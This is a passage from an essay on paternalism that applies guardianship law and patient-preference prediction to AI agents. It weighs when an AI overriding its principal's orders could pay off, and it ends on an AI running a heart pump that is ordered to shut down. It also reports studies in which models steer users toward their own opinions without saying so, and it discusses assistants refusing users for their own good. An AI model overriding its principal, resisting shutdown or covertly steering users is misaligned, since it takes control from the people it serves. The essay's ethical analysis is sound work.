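All these reforms are based on the assumption that guardianship is acceptable if courts supervise it properly. Many disability-rights campaigners reject that assumption, citing Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and governments must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity means having rights and being able to make decisions that the law recognises. It differs from decision-making capacity, which is a person's actual ability to make decisions.

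In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities published *General Comment No. 1*, its interpretation of Article 12. The committee concluded that governments may not take away someone's legal capacity because of poor decision-making ability, and that they must replace guardianship with supported decision-making. It also objected to capacity tests, partly because officials apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way, while other adults can make bad decisions about marriage or money without being tested. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so American courts do not have to follow it.

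In supported decision-making, people choose someone they trust to help them understand a decision and communicate what they have decided. The supporter may explain, advise and argue, but cannot overrule them. The uniform act requires courts to consider this alternative before they appoint a guardian. Lanier described a similar role in Stryker's life: "He made all of his decisions. I was just there for backup."

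Some people cannot reach a decision however much support they get. An unconscious patient cannot choose between two operations, and a person with very advanced dementia may not understand that there is a choice, so somebody else has to decide. The committee accepts that it may be impossible to find out what a person wants, even after serious efforts, and in such cases it wants others to follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests. But whoever does the interpreting is still making the decision. If the law classes that person as a supporter, it may also drop the requirements for a bond, an inventory and an annual report, which would make an abusive supporter harder to catch than Fierle was. Australia and Canada joined the convention on the understanding that it allows some substitute decision-making.

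This reply defeats the case for abolishing guardianship completely, but it doesn't cover everyone under guardianship. Spears and Stryker, for example, could both say what they wanted. The uniform act already tells guardians to begin with what the ward would have chosen, which is close to the committee's standard. The act and the committee still differ, mainly over the act's exception for unreasonable harm. The committee would not let anyone override a disabled person's known wishes to protect that person, while the act sometimes would. A soft paternalist would side with the act when a ward cannot understand the danger, as when a delirious patient pulls out a drip, but should side with the committee when the ward does understand it.

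Supported decision-making suits an AI agent much better than guardianship does. The uniform act lists "appropriate technological assistance" among the less restrictive alternatives. An agent could help keep the woman out of guardianship by explaining the bank's offer in simple terms, reminding her of the deadline and passing on her answer, but it would no longer be supporting her decision if it ignored that answer.

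### What a court adds even when it fails

The courts failed Spears for years and failed Stryker completely. But both guardians got their power from a court, and neither could stop the court from taking it back. Jamie Spears lost control of his daughter's estate when Penny suspended him. Fierle's lawyers tried to have Thorpe disqualified from her cases, but she could not keep her authority over 98 people once a judge decided to remove it. Dax Cowart's doctors, by contrast, never had court permission that a judge could withdraw.

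The process also left a record written partly by people other than those whose conduct it documented. The hospital had to tell the court in writing why Stryker needed a guardian and who his relatives were, so investigators could later compare the petition with the hospital's own files and discover that the claim about his daughter was false. If an AI agent overrode its principal without applying to anyone, the only such record would be whatever the agent chose to write about itself.

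These advantages came too late for Stryker, and they would not have helped Spears if she had never spoken up. Letting others withdraw a power limits how long mistakes last and how many people they affect, though it doesn't prevent them, and it works only if someone notices the mistakes and the holder cannot resist the withdrawal.

The woman gave her AI agent its power to negotiate with the bank, so legally it is more like someone who holds her power of attorney than like a guardian. She can normally cancel a power of attorney while she has capacity, and she withdraws the agent's only authority when she orders it to shut down. If she has lost capacity, somebody may need to take over, but a power of attorney does not let its holder appoint themselves her guardian. Her brother would have to apply to a court for that, and so would anyone who wanted the agent to carry on against her wishes.

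## Predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes: how often surrogates and algorithms are right

Under the uniform act, guardians are supposed to choose what the ward would have chosen. The same standard generally applies in American law to relatives who decide for an unconscious patient, whom doctors call surrogates. To meet it, surrogates must predict what the patient would want. Researchers have measured how often they get it right, and others have built algorithms that try to do better. An AI that overrides an order because its principal "would really want" something else is making a similar prediction, so these results give some idea of how far anyone could trust it.

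### Testing a relative's guess

An unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate guessed correctly, so researchers test patients who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness and a treatment, ask the patient whether they would want the treatment, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, on a ventilator and unlikely to wake. Researchers ask whether the patient would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

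In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarised their 2006 review of 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues suspected that surrogates are even less accurate in real cases, when they are under stress and have complicated medical facts to absorb.

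Later studies found similar average accuracy, but with a wide spread. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies of surrogates for people with dementia and found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100. The 100 per cent result comes from a 2009 experiment with only 14 patient-surrogate pairs, in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia before answering. Results were mixed on whether conversations about care improve accuracy. In one study of 300 pairs, a detailed conversation about end-of-life care was associated with 89 per cent higher odds of a correct prediction, but another study of 2,750 pairs found no benefit.

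Surrogates also tend to be overconfident. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults over 50 whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. Yet 27 per cent were wrong about whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and others said they had no idea.

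Even these scores can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because it is easy to predict a choice that nearly everyone makes. In one hypothetical stroke scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the choices correctly. But only five patients refused the drug, and surrogates predicted just one of those refusals. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.18 in this scenario and about zero in another.

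In the Swiss survey, about 95 per cent of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover. Partners predicted the answer correctly 81 per cent of the time. A stranger who assumed that everyone would forgo treatment would have been right more often, but wrong about everyone who wanted to be kept alive. Substituted judgment exists largely for the sake of patients with unusual wishes, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well anyone predicts those.

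### From population averages to a model of one patient

Relatives often do no better than a simple rule, so a good rule might help them. Shalowitz and colleagues tested one based on American opinion surveys. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates did better than in the full review.

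The rule treated all patients alike. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would distinguish between them. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the people surveyed and estimate the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. It might show, for instance, that 90 per cent of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

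Critics objected that predicting what people like the patient want is a poor way to respect the patient's own values. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised predictor, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train an existing language model on material by or about one person, such as emails, health records, questionnaires, interviews and, with permission, social media posts. Doctors or relatives would describe the medical situation, and the model would predict what the patient would choose. It could also give reasons, for example by citing an email in which the patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that.

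The proposal's supporters intend the P4 to inform relatives and doctors, who would still make the decision. People could also use it while they are well to draft an advance directive, a document setting out which treatments they would accept. This avoids much of the difficulty, because they know their own wishes and can correct the model's mistakes.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the P4, warned that a model given further training could still reproduce views common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite view. It would then be wrong about the same patients as the stranger in the Swiss example. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly the personal material influences the model. Only tests on people with minority preferences can show whether the adjustment works.

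### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Starke and Jox later helped build a predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey to predict whether they would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, a second on information that hospitals would probably have on record, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

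*When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, reports that partners were right only about 58 per cent of the time, but many had answered "don't know". In the study by Meier and colleagues, 27 per cent were wrong. Together, these figures suggest that partners who gave an answer were right about 68 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because the samples differ slightly, but it makes the algorithm's lead look much smaller. The algorithm's main advantage over partners may be that it always answers.

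The best model was also only about seven percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone, which would have been right for the 63 per cent of Meier and colleagues' sample who wanted CPR. The podcast's hosts, an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, also note that basic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of personal values. This is a problem for the P4, whose appeal is that it would rely on what makes a patient different from others of the same age and sex.

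Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested a language model more directly. They created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people who had had cancer. Each patient faced 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53 per cent when given five choices, barely better than chance, and 64 per cent when given ten. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may need fewer examples, but few patients leave behind even ten clear choices between cancer treatments.

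NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports the highest score, 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns people's priorities by taking them through a series of scenarios. The announcement does not specify how many people took part or whether they answered before seeing the prototype's suggestion. The order matters because people may agree with a plausible suggestion that they would not have come up with themselves.

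Total accuracy can also mislead because it can rise without a model getting better at telling patients apart. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) examines forecasts of death after patients leave hospital. If a model predicts death too often, a prompt that makes it predict death less often can raise its accuracy, even if the model is no better at identifying which patients will die. A preference predictor could likewise raise its accuracy by giving the more common answer more often. Developers should therefore report total accuracy together with the number of refusals a predictor correctly predicts and the number it wrongly predicts.

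Patients change their minds, which also limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model could reproduce perfectly what someone said two years ago and still be wrong about what they would say now. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody may ever find out whether the prediction was right. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario et al., 2025) argues that a predictor must be clinically relevant as well as accurate, and uses urgent decisions about patients with severe brain injuries as its example.

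### The charge of "AI paternalism"

In 2023 the Journal of Medical Ethics published an early proposal for predicting patients' goals of care by algorithm, along with several replies. One reply, *Artificial intelligence paternalism* (2023), warned that the proposed framework risked paternalism by AI and called for safeguards before anyone used such algorithms on patients. It also acknowledged that most living wills intensive care doctors see are generic and lack context, so they give little help with the decision at hand, which is the problem the algorithms are meant to solve.

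Treating an unconscious patient according to a prediction of their wishes is not paternalism in the strict sense, because the patient is not making a choice that anyone could interfere with. Kerr and Gruben's *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* reports a broader criticism, that having someone else decide is inherently paternalistic even if they mean well. But someone has to decide for an unconscious patient, and following the patient's probable wishes seems less paternalistic than following a doctor's opinion of what is good for them.

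The charge is more serious when the reasoning behind predictors is applied to people who can speak for themselves. The case for an algorithm starts from the fact that relatives are often wrong, but patients are often wrong about their own future preferences too, as Dax Cowart was about whether he could be happy. Even if error is a good enough reason to prefer an algorithm to a relative, it doesn't follow that an accurate enough algorithm should prevail over the patient. A relative's authority depends partly on how well they represent the patient, so evidence that they do it badly counts against them, whereas Ms B's right to refuse the ventilator did not depend on how well she could predict her own feelings.

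Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the P4's critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They give it the narrow role of supplying information about what a patient probably wanted, usually alongside relatives and doctors who could question it. Ideally, patients would agree to its use in advance and choose which data it could draw on. Some critics demand certainty, and they reply that no relative can offer it either and that some patients have no relatives to ask. They concede that the case for the P4 would be strongest if it proved substantially more accurate than people.

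This is a convincing reply to the charge of paternalism as long as the tool is only advisory. Someone who asks for a predictor in an advance directive has consented to it, as Odysseus consented to being tied to the mast. But an accurate tool may be hard to disregard. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* suggests that if the P4 worked as well as its inventors hope, relatives and doctors might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it. The hospital treated Fierle's appointment as settling whether Stryker should have a do-not-resuscitate order, and a hospital could treat a 90 per cent prediction the same way.

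Caregivers can also influence the AI. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI medical advisers on fixed patient cases while changing what a simulated caregiver asked for and how. Some caregivers expressed fear or guilt, and others stressed practical constraints. The advisers sometimes gave way to a caregiver who wanted the inferior treatment. If an algorithm predicting a patient's wishes gave way to her distressed son, it would present his wishes as hers, and the prediction would seem neutral because it came from a machine.

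Other critics question whether an accurate prediction is enough to respect the patient. If a restaurant correctly guessed a customer's order and served it before she opened the menu, she would get the meal she wanted without having chosen it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and an ethical claim, that others should act on the answer, and a predictor addresses only the factual question. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) argues that respecting autonomy means more than delivering the "right" treatment, and that better reasons for using predictors are to honour the patient's identity and relieve the burden on relatives.

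*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes a more practical objection. If the patient left relevant evidence of their wishes, people can consult it without a P4. If they did not, training a model on unrelated data, such as their restaurant reviews, will not supply it. This dilemma is slightly too simple, because a model could find the one relevant message in thirty years of email, which is too much for a grieving family to search quickly. But the family could then read the message themselves instead of trusting a prediction.

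All of these tools are for patients who cannot say what they want. The woman who tells her AI agent to stop negotiating with the bank has said what she wants. If the agent kept negotiating because it predicted she would want that, the prediction would need to be accurate enough to outweigh her own instruction, which is normally the best evidence of her wishes.

### How many flagged orders are mistaken

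Suppose that 2 per cent of the orders an AI receives are mistaken, in the sense that the person giving the order would withdraw it once they understood the facts and could weigh them. The AI flags 95 per cent of the mistaken orders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones, which makes it far more accurate than any of the predictors above. It overrides every order it flags.

Suppose an AI reviews 10,000 orders, of which 200 are mistaken. It flags 190 of the mistaken orders and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only 190 of the 680 flagged orders, or about 28 per cent, are mistaken. Most of its overrides therefore block orders that the person meant and would stand by. Capacity assessment has the same weakness when few of the people assessed lack capacity.

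Overriding could still be worthwhile if a correct override does much more good than a wrong one does harm. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged order is mistaken, *B* the benefit of a correct override and *C* the cost of a wrong one, both measured against simply obeying. The expected value of overriding is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). With 190 correct overrides for every 490 wrong ones, *B* must be more than about 2.6 times *C* (490/190). Saving a life might easily meet that condition if a mistake caused only an hour's delay, but saving a house might not if a mistake meant taking over a clear-headed woman's affairs.

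The result depends heavily on how common mistaken orders are. The table keeps the AI's accuracy the same and changes only that.

| Share of all orders that are mistaken | Share of flagged orders that are mistaken | *B* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 52.6 × *C* |
| 0.5% | 8.7% | 10.5 × *C* |
| 2% | 27.9% | 2.6 × *C* |
| 5% | 50% | 1 × *C* |
| 10% | 67.9% | 0.47 × *C* |
| 20% | 82.6% | 0.21 × *C* |

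The bottom rows support the case for overriding. A fifth or more of the orders people send under heavy sedation might well be mistaken, and an AI that flagged one as mistaken would usually be right. The top rows are more like ordinary use, in which people nearly always mean what they type. If a developer measured an AI's accuracy on a ward of delirious patients and then released it to the public, far more of its overrides would be wrong than the trial had suggested.

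Accuracy matters just as much. Suppose the AI caught only 70 per cent of mistaken orders and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound ones, which is roughly as accurate as the best Swiss model. If 2 per cent of orders were mistaken, fewer than 5 per cent of its flags would be correct, and *B* would have to be more than 21 times *C*.

### What the calculation omits

The formula compares overriding with obeying but leaves out asking. Suppose the AI sends a short warning before it acts on any of its 680 flags, and that nine out of ten people who gave a mistaken order withdraw it, while everyone who gave a sound order repeats it. That leaves 19 mistaken orders and 490 sound ones, so fewer than 4 per cent of the repeated orders are mistaken. *B* would have to be nearly 26 times *C* to justify overriding them. The warning alone achieves most of the benefit of overriding, and a repeated instruction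 is strong evidence that the person means it. The exception is people too delirious to understand a warning, for whom the AI needs someone else to ask.

The formula also takes *B* and *C* as given, although they depend on what the person values. An agent that counted the market price of the woman's house but gave no weight to her wish to run her own life would set *C* close to zero. The threshold would then also be close to zero, so the slightest suspicion would justify overriding her. An AI would also need to know its error rates and the true share of mistaken orders. The formula doesn't provide these, and the AI's estimate of its own reliability may be wrong.

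An average error rate can hide large differences between people. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, and asks "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?" An AI that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound orders overall might flag 2 per cent from people whose values were common in its training data and 20 per cent from a religious minority. Members of that minority would then lose control of the AI far more often, only because their wishes were harder to predict.

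Wrong overrides also make every order less dependable. If the AI overrides 5 per cent of sound orders, its stop button fails one time in twenty when a clear-headed person presses it. People who know this will trust the button less even when it works. Adding up the harm from each separate override leaves out this loss of trust.

Finally, the formula doesn't count any harm from a correct override. Many people would object to an AI overriding them even if it turned out to be right, as Cowart objected to his doctors. One way to include this is to subtract a harm *W* for every override, right or wrong. Overriding then has positive expected value only if *p* is greater than (*C* + *W*)/(*B* + *C*). In the original example, if *W* is as large as *C*, the benefit has to be more than 6.2 times *C* instead of 2.6. If *W* is as large as *B*, overriding never has positive expected value, even when the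 AI is certain to be right.

A soft paternalist would count *W* only when the person's choice was informed and voluntary, as it is once the man on the unsafe bridge knows the danger. Others would reject *W* altogether because they think a competent person's refusal settles the matter, as it does for medical treatment in English law, so nobody else should weigh it against other considerations.

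## AI assistants that refuse or steer users for their own good

Most people who use AI chatbots ask for advice or help with a task and never give an order that the chatbot would have to override. The chatbot affects their choices through what it tells them, leaves out or refuses to do. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, included the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. OpenAI wanted the assistant to encourage the user to rest and to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and counted listing the flights as a violation.

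### Warning, declining, restricting and steering

An assistant that lists flights for a user but adds that they may be deciding on impulse has only warned them. This isn't paternalism, because the user can still do everything they could do before. Mill thought people should likewise only warn someone who is about to cross a bridge that might collapse.

Declining to search for flights has a paternalistic motive but interferes very little, since the user can book on an airline's website within minutes. The refusal would interfere much more if the assistant held the user's passwords and payment details.

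A company can also bar its assistant from doing certain things for anyone, however much a user explains or insists. A rule against helping people build bombs is not paternalistic, because it protects others. But a rule against giving advice on suicide mainly protects the user, so it is paternalistic towards an adult who has considered the matter carefully and objects. That adult can still look elsewhere, although this becomes harder if every large AI company adopts the same rule.

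Suppose instead that the assistant agrees to help but shows only the most expensive flights so that the user will give up. This is the clearest paternalism of the four, even though the user appears free throughout. The assistant has interfered with the decision itself, and the user can't object to something they haven't noticed. If the assistant steered the user for a purpose other than the user's own good, such as winning them over to its opinion, that would be manipulation but not paternalism.

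### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

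OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Its example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, even a very accurate preference predictor would not justify disobeying someone who can speak for themselves.

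Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show a model how to handle difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case because a warning takes a few seconds to read, but the case of the sleepless traveller is harder because the same warning may have no effect.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developers who build products on its models, then those of users. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI made as many as possible into defaults that context alone could override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". But the ban on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania was a "root" rule, which no user could waive. The rules also limited what the assistant could do to protect someone. If a stranger was loitering outside a user's home, it was supposed to tell the user to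 call the emergency services, not contact the police itself.

OpenAI holds the authority, and its models apply its rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions the models considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An assistant should therefore help write a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification.

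This arrangement is better than the one at Bournewood, where no rule settled when staff could admit someone like HL, because OpenAI publishes its rules in advance and anyone can criticise them. But OpenAI's staff have the final say over the text, and the rule about mania leaves the model to judge who seems manic, usually from typed messages alone.

### Users in distress and users under 18

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that the company launched in May. An adult user can name a friend, relative or carer for OpenAI to notify if the user may be in danger. Automated systems flag conversations for trained reviewers to examine. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the reviewers alert the contact only if they find an acute risk, and OpenAI aims to review each case in less than an hour.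 The alert contains no chat transcripts, and the user can remove the contact at any time.

The user agrees to this in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, though Odysseus could not untie himself. A person also checks whatever the software flags before anyone acts on it. If the software is wrong, the user may get an awkward phone call from a friend, but nobody has taken a decision away from them.

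Younger users have less choice. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. The first is to "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Parents can adjust their children's settings. OpenAI has begun rolling out software that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version, and adults can verify their age to leave it.

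Mill's exception for children covers much of this, but some adults will have to prove that they are adults. That reverses the presumption in English law that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise. The reversal is easier to accept for age than for capacity, because an adult can prove their age once, but no document proves that someone is thinking clearly at a given moment.

### Models that steer advice towards their own opinions

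The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbade an assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda, including by hiding or selectively emphasising relevant facts. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues tested how far six models from several companies steer people towards the models' own opinions.

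The researchers used 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side six times per question. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a particular side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise such a user who had to make the decision. Two other AI models scored how strongly each reply favoured either side, from −4 to +4.

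Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's side and *b* the score when the user leans against it, with positive scores favouring the model's side. The study's two measures are

influence of the model's opinion = (*a* + *b*)/2

influence of the user's opinion = (*a* − *b*)/2

A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 and then −4, so its own opinion has an influence of 0 and the user's has an influence of 4. A model that always backs its own side scores +4 both times, so its own opinion has an influence of 4 and the user's has 0.

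When the researchers asked for an argument, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength, so they could set their own opinions aside. But in the discussions, replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46 per cent of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16 per cent when it agreed with the user. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Models disclosed a view more often when the user had a real decision to make, but still in only 15 per cent of replies.

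On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two other models mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. Yet when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent. Neutral replies can therefore come from a model with strong opinions or from one without them.

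Pradhan and colleagues could also examine the internal activity of three models. Ministral 14B almost always followed the user on policy, but a simple classifier could still identify from its activity which side it had chosen, with 88 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 53 per cent. Altering this signal reversed the advice of two of the three models, which is good evidence that their opinions help cause the steering.

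The study measured what models wrote and did not test whether they changed anyone's mind. Pradhan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI advice swayed people who knew its source, but also evidence that the effect of ordinary conversation can be too small to detect. Criticism can also be useful, but a user who doesn't know the model has taken a side may mistake its opinion for the balance of the evidence.

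Nothing in the results suggests that the models steered people for their own good, so this was not paternalism. But a well-meaning developer could use the same method, and users would find it just as hard to notice. An agent that kept stressing the reasons to continue negotiating with the bank might keep the woman from ever ordering it to stop, so it would never need to disobey her.

### Users who ask to be told what to do

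Some users try to hand their decisions over to an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

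Some users called the AI "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "you know better than me". Others spent 50 to 100 exchanges or more getting romantic messages from the AI to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted sending messages the AI had written, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user did next. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received higher approval than average. Momentary approval may be a poor guide to what is good for people, or some people may really want to defer. Sharma and colleagues allow for both explanations and do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose it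 freely.

An assistant is not being paternalistic when it makes a decision at the user's request, but it comes closer to paternalism when it refuses for the sake of the user's independence. In OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user asks whether to break up with someone, and the approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". The example illustrated a root rule, which users cannot override even if they sincerely want a verdict. The refusal is easy to defend because the user still makes the decision and can ask a friend, but it shows that a company can restrict users in the name of their autonomy.

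The same difficulty affects attempts to measure how well AI treats people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 809 measures of how they affect users, including users' sense of agency and judgement. Another AI played a teenager or an adult in 48,540 conversations of six turns each, and an AI judge scored the results. Models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the tests for it and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent of the tests for that. Human experts reviewed a sample of cases, and in 83.3 per cent of these most of the experts agreed with the judge.

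These totals also cover subjects such as privacy, health and discrimination, so they do not measure respect for autonomy alone. Because the simulated users pressure the models, the harm figure does not show how often models cause harm in ordinary conversations. ImpactBench also counts completing a student's task without teaching the student anything as harmful. That is sensible for a child learning algebra, but an adult who only wants the answer might find a high-scoring assistant paternalistic.

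### Training assistants for long-term well-being

The findings on user approval support a proposal by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Developers usually train assistants partly on people's ratings of single replies, which favours whatever pleases the user immediately. For example, a user might keep asking whether a love interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer on any one evening, but hearing it for several weeks may let the user put off facing an obvious rejection. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to disappoint people when necessary, as good therapists and mentors do.

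Under the proposal, a user could choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through or a coach that challenges the user. Developers would ask volunteers days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards their goals, and could eventually train models on the answers. The assistant would also watch for growing distress, lost sleep, repeated requests for reassurance and dependence on it for ordinary decisions. It might respond by slowing the conversation, describing the pattern and asking whether the user wanted a different mode.

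Anderson and colleagues take the charge of paternalism seriously and offer three safeguards: users opt in, the assistant briefly gives its reasons when it disagrees, and users can overrule it or leave the mode. *Positive Alignment* similarly distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

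For a competent adult, these safeguards answer most of the objection. Someone who asks for a coach and can dismiss it at any time is not being interfered with against their will. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism remains, because the default mode and the names of the alternatives can influence which mode people choose. They want someone to audit the default and the names as well.

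Training an assistant to reduce users' later regret is risky because it can do so by persuading people that they chose well, as well as by helping them choose better. An assistant that talks to someone every day has many chances to persuade them, so follow-up surveys would have the same weakness as the later gratitude of a patient whom doctors treated by force. Measures that the assistant cannot easily influence, such as whether the user repaid a debt, would be better evidence.

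### When the user's judgement is impaired

The safeguards work worst for the people who most need protection. The sleepless traveller may never have opted in, and if they opted in last month, while well, they can still leave the mode tonight. An override that is available to everyone is also available to someone in a manic episode. Giving reasons helps only if the user can weigh them, and Anderson and colleagues describe reports of delusional users who asked an assistant for a sanity check, only for the request to become part of the delusion.

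Removing the override would turn the coach into something like a guardian appointed without a court. A soft paternalist might still accept a short restriction while someone assessed whether the user could make the decision. But an assistant would often restrict the wrong people. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, as in the study by Sharma and colleagues, and an assistant detects 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 300,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 14,950, so only about 6 per cent of its flags would be right. Many severely vulnerable users would also have the capacity to make the decision themselves.

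Because so many flags are false alarms, an assistant should respond to one only in ways a healthy user could easily tolerate. It could ask when the traveller last slept, suggest waiting until morning or offer to contact someone they trust. It could even decline to book the flight, because a well-rested traveller would lose only a few minutes by booking it elsewhere. Hiding the cheap flights would be worse, because a misjudged traveller would not know there was anything to correct.

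A better option for people who know they are prone to mania is to choose stricter limits while they are well. For example, they could require a day's delay before the assistant books any flight or before they can remove their trusted contact. The delay would apply even when they wanted to escape it, but on terms they had set themselves. It would not help someone having a first episode, who had no reason to plan for one. For that person, an assistant can do little more than refuse requests that would make things worse and try to involve another person.

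## An AI that believes a shutdown order will harm its principal

An AI agent that controls a medical device can injure someone by obeying an order or by ignoring one. Suppose an agent runs the pump that gives a man with severe heart failure a continuous dose of a heart drug at home. At two in the morning the man, who is the agent's principal, tells it to shut down. If the agent stops at once, the pump will stop too, and within minutes his blood pressure will fall far enough to harm him, perhaps fatally. A nurse is on call, and the pump has a basic mode that delivers the drug at a fixed rate without the agent until someone presses a stop button on the pump's side.

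### Stopping, warning, handing over and refusing

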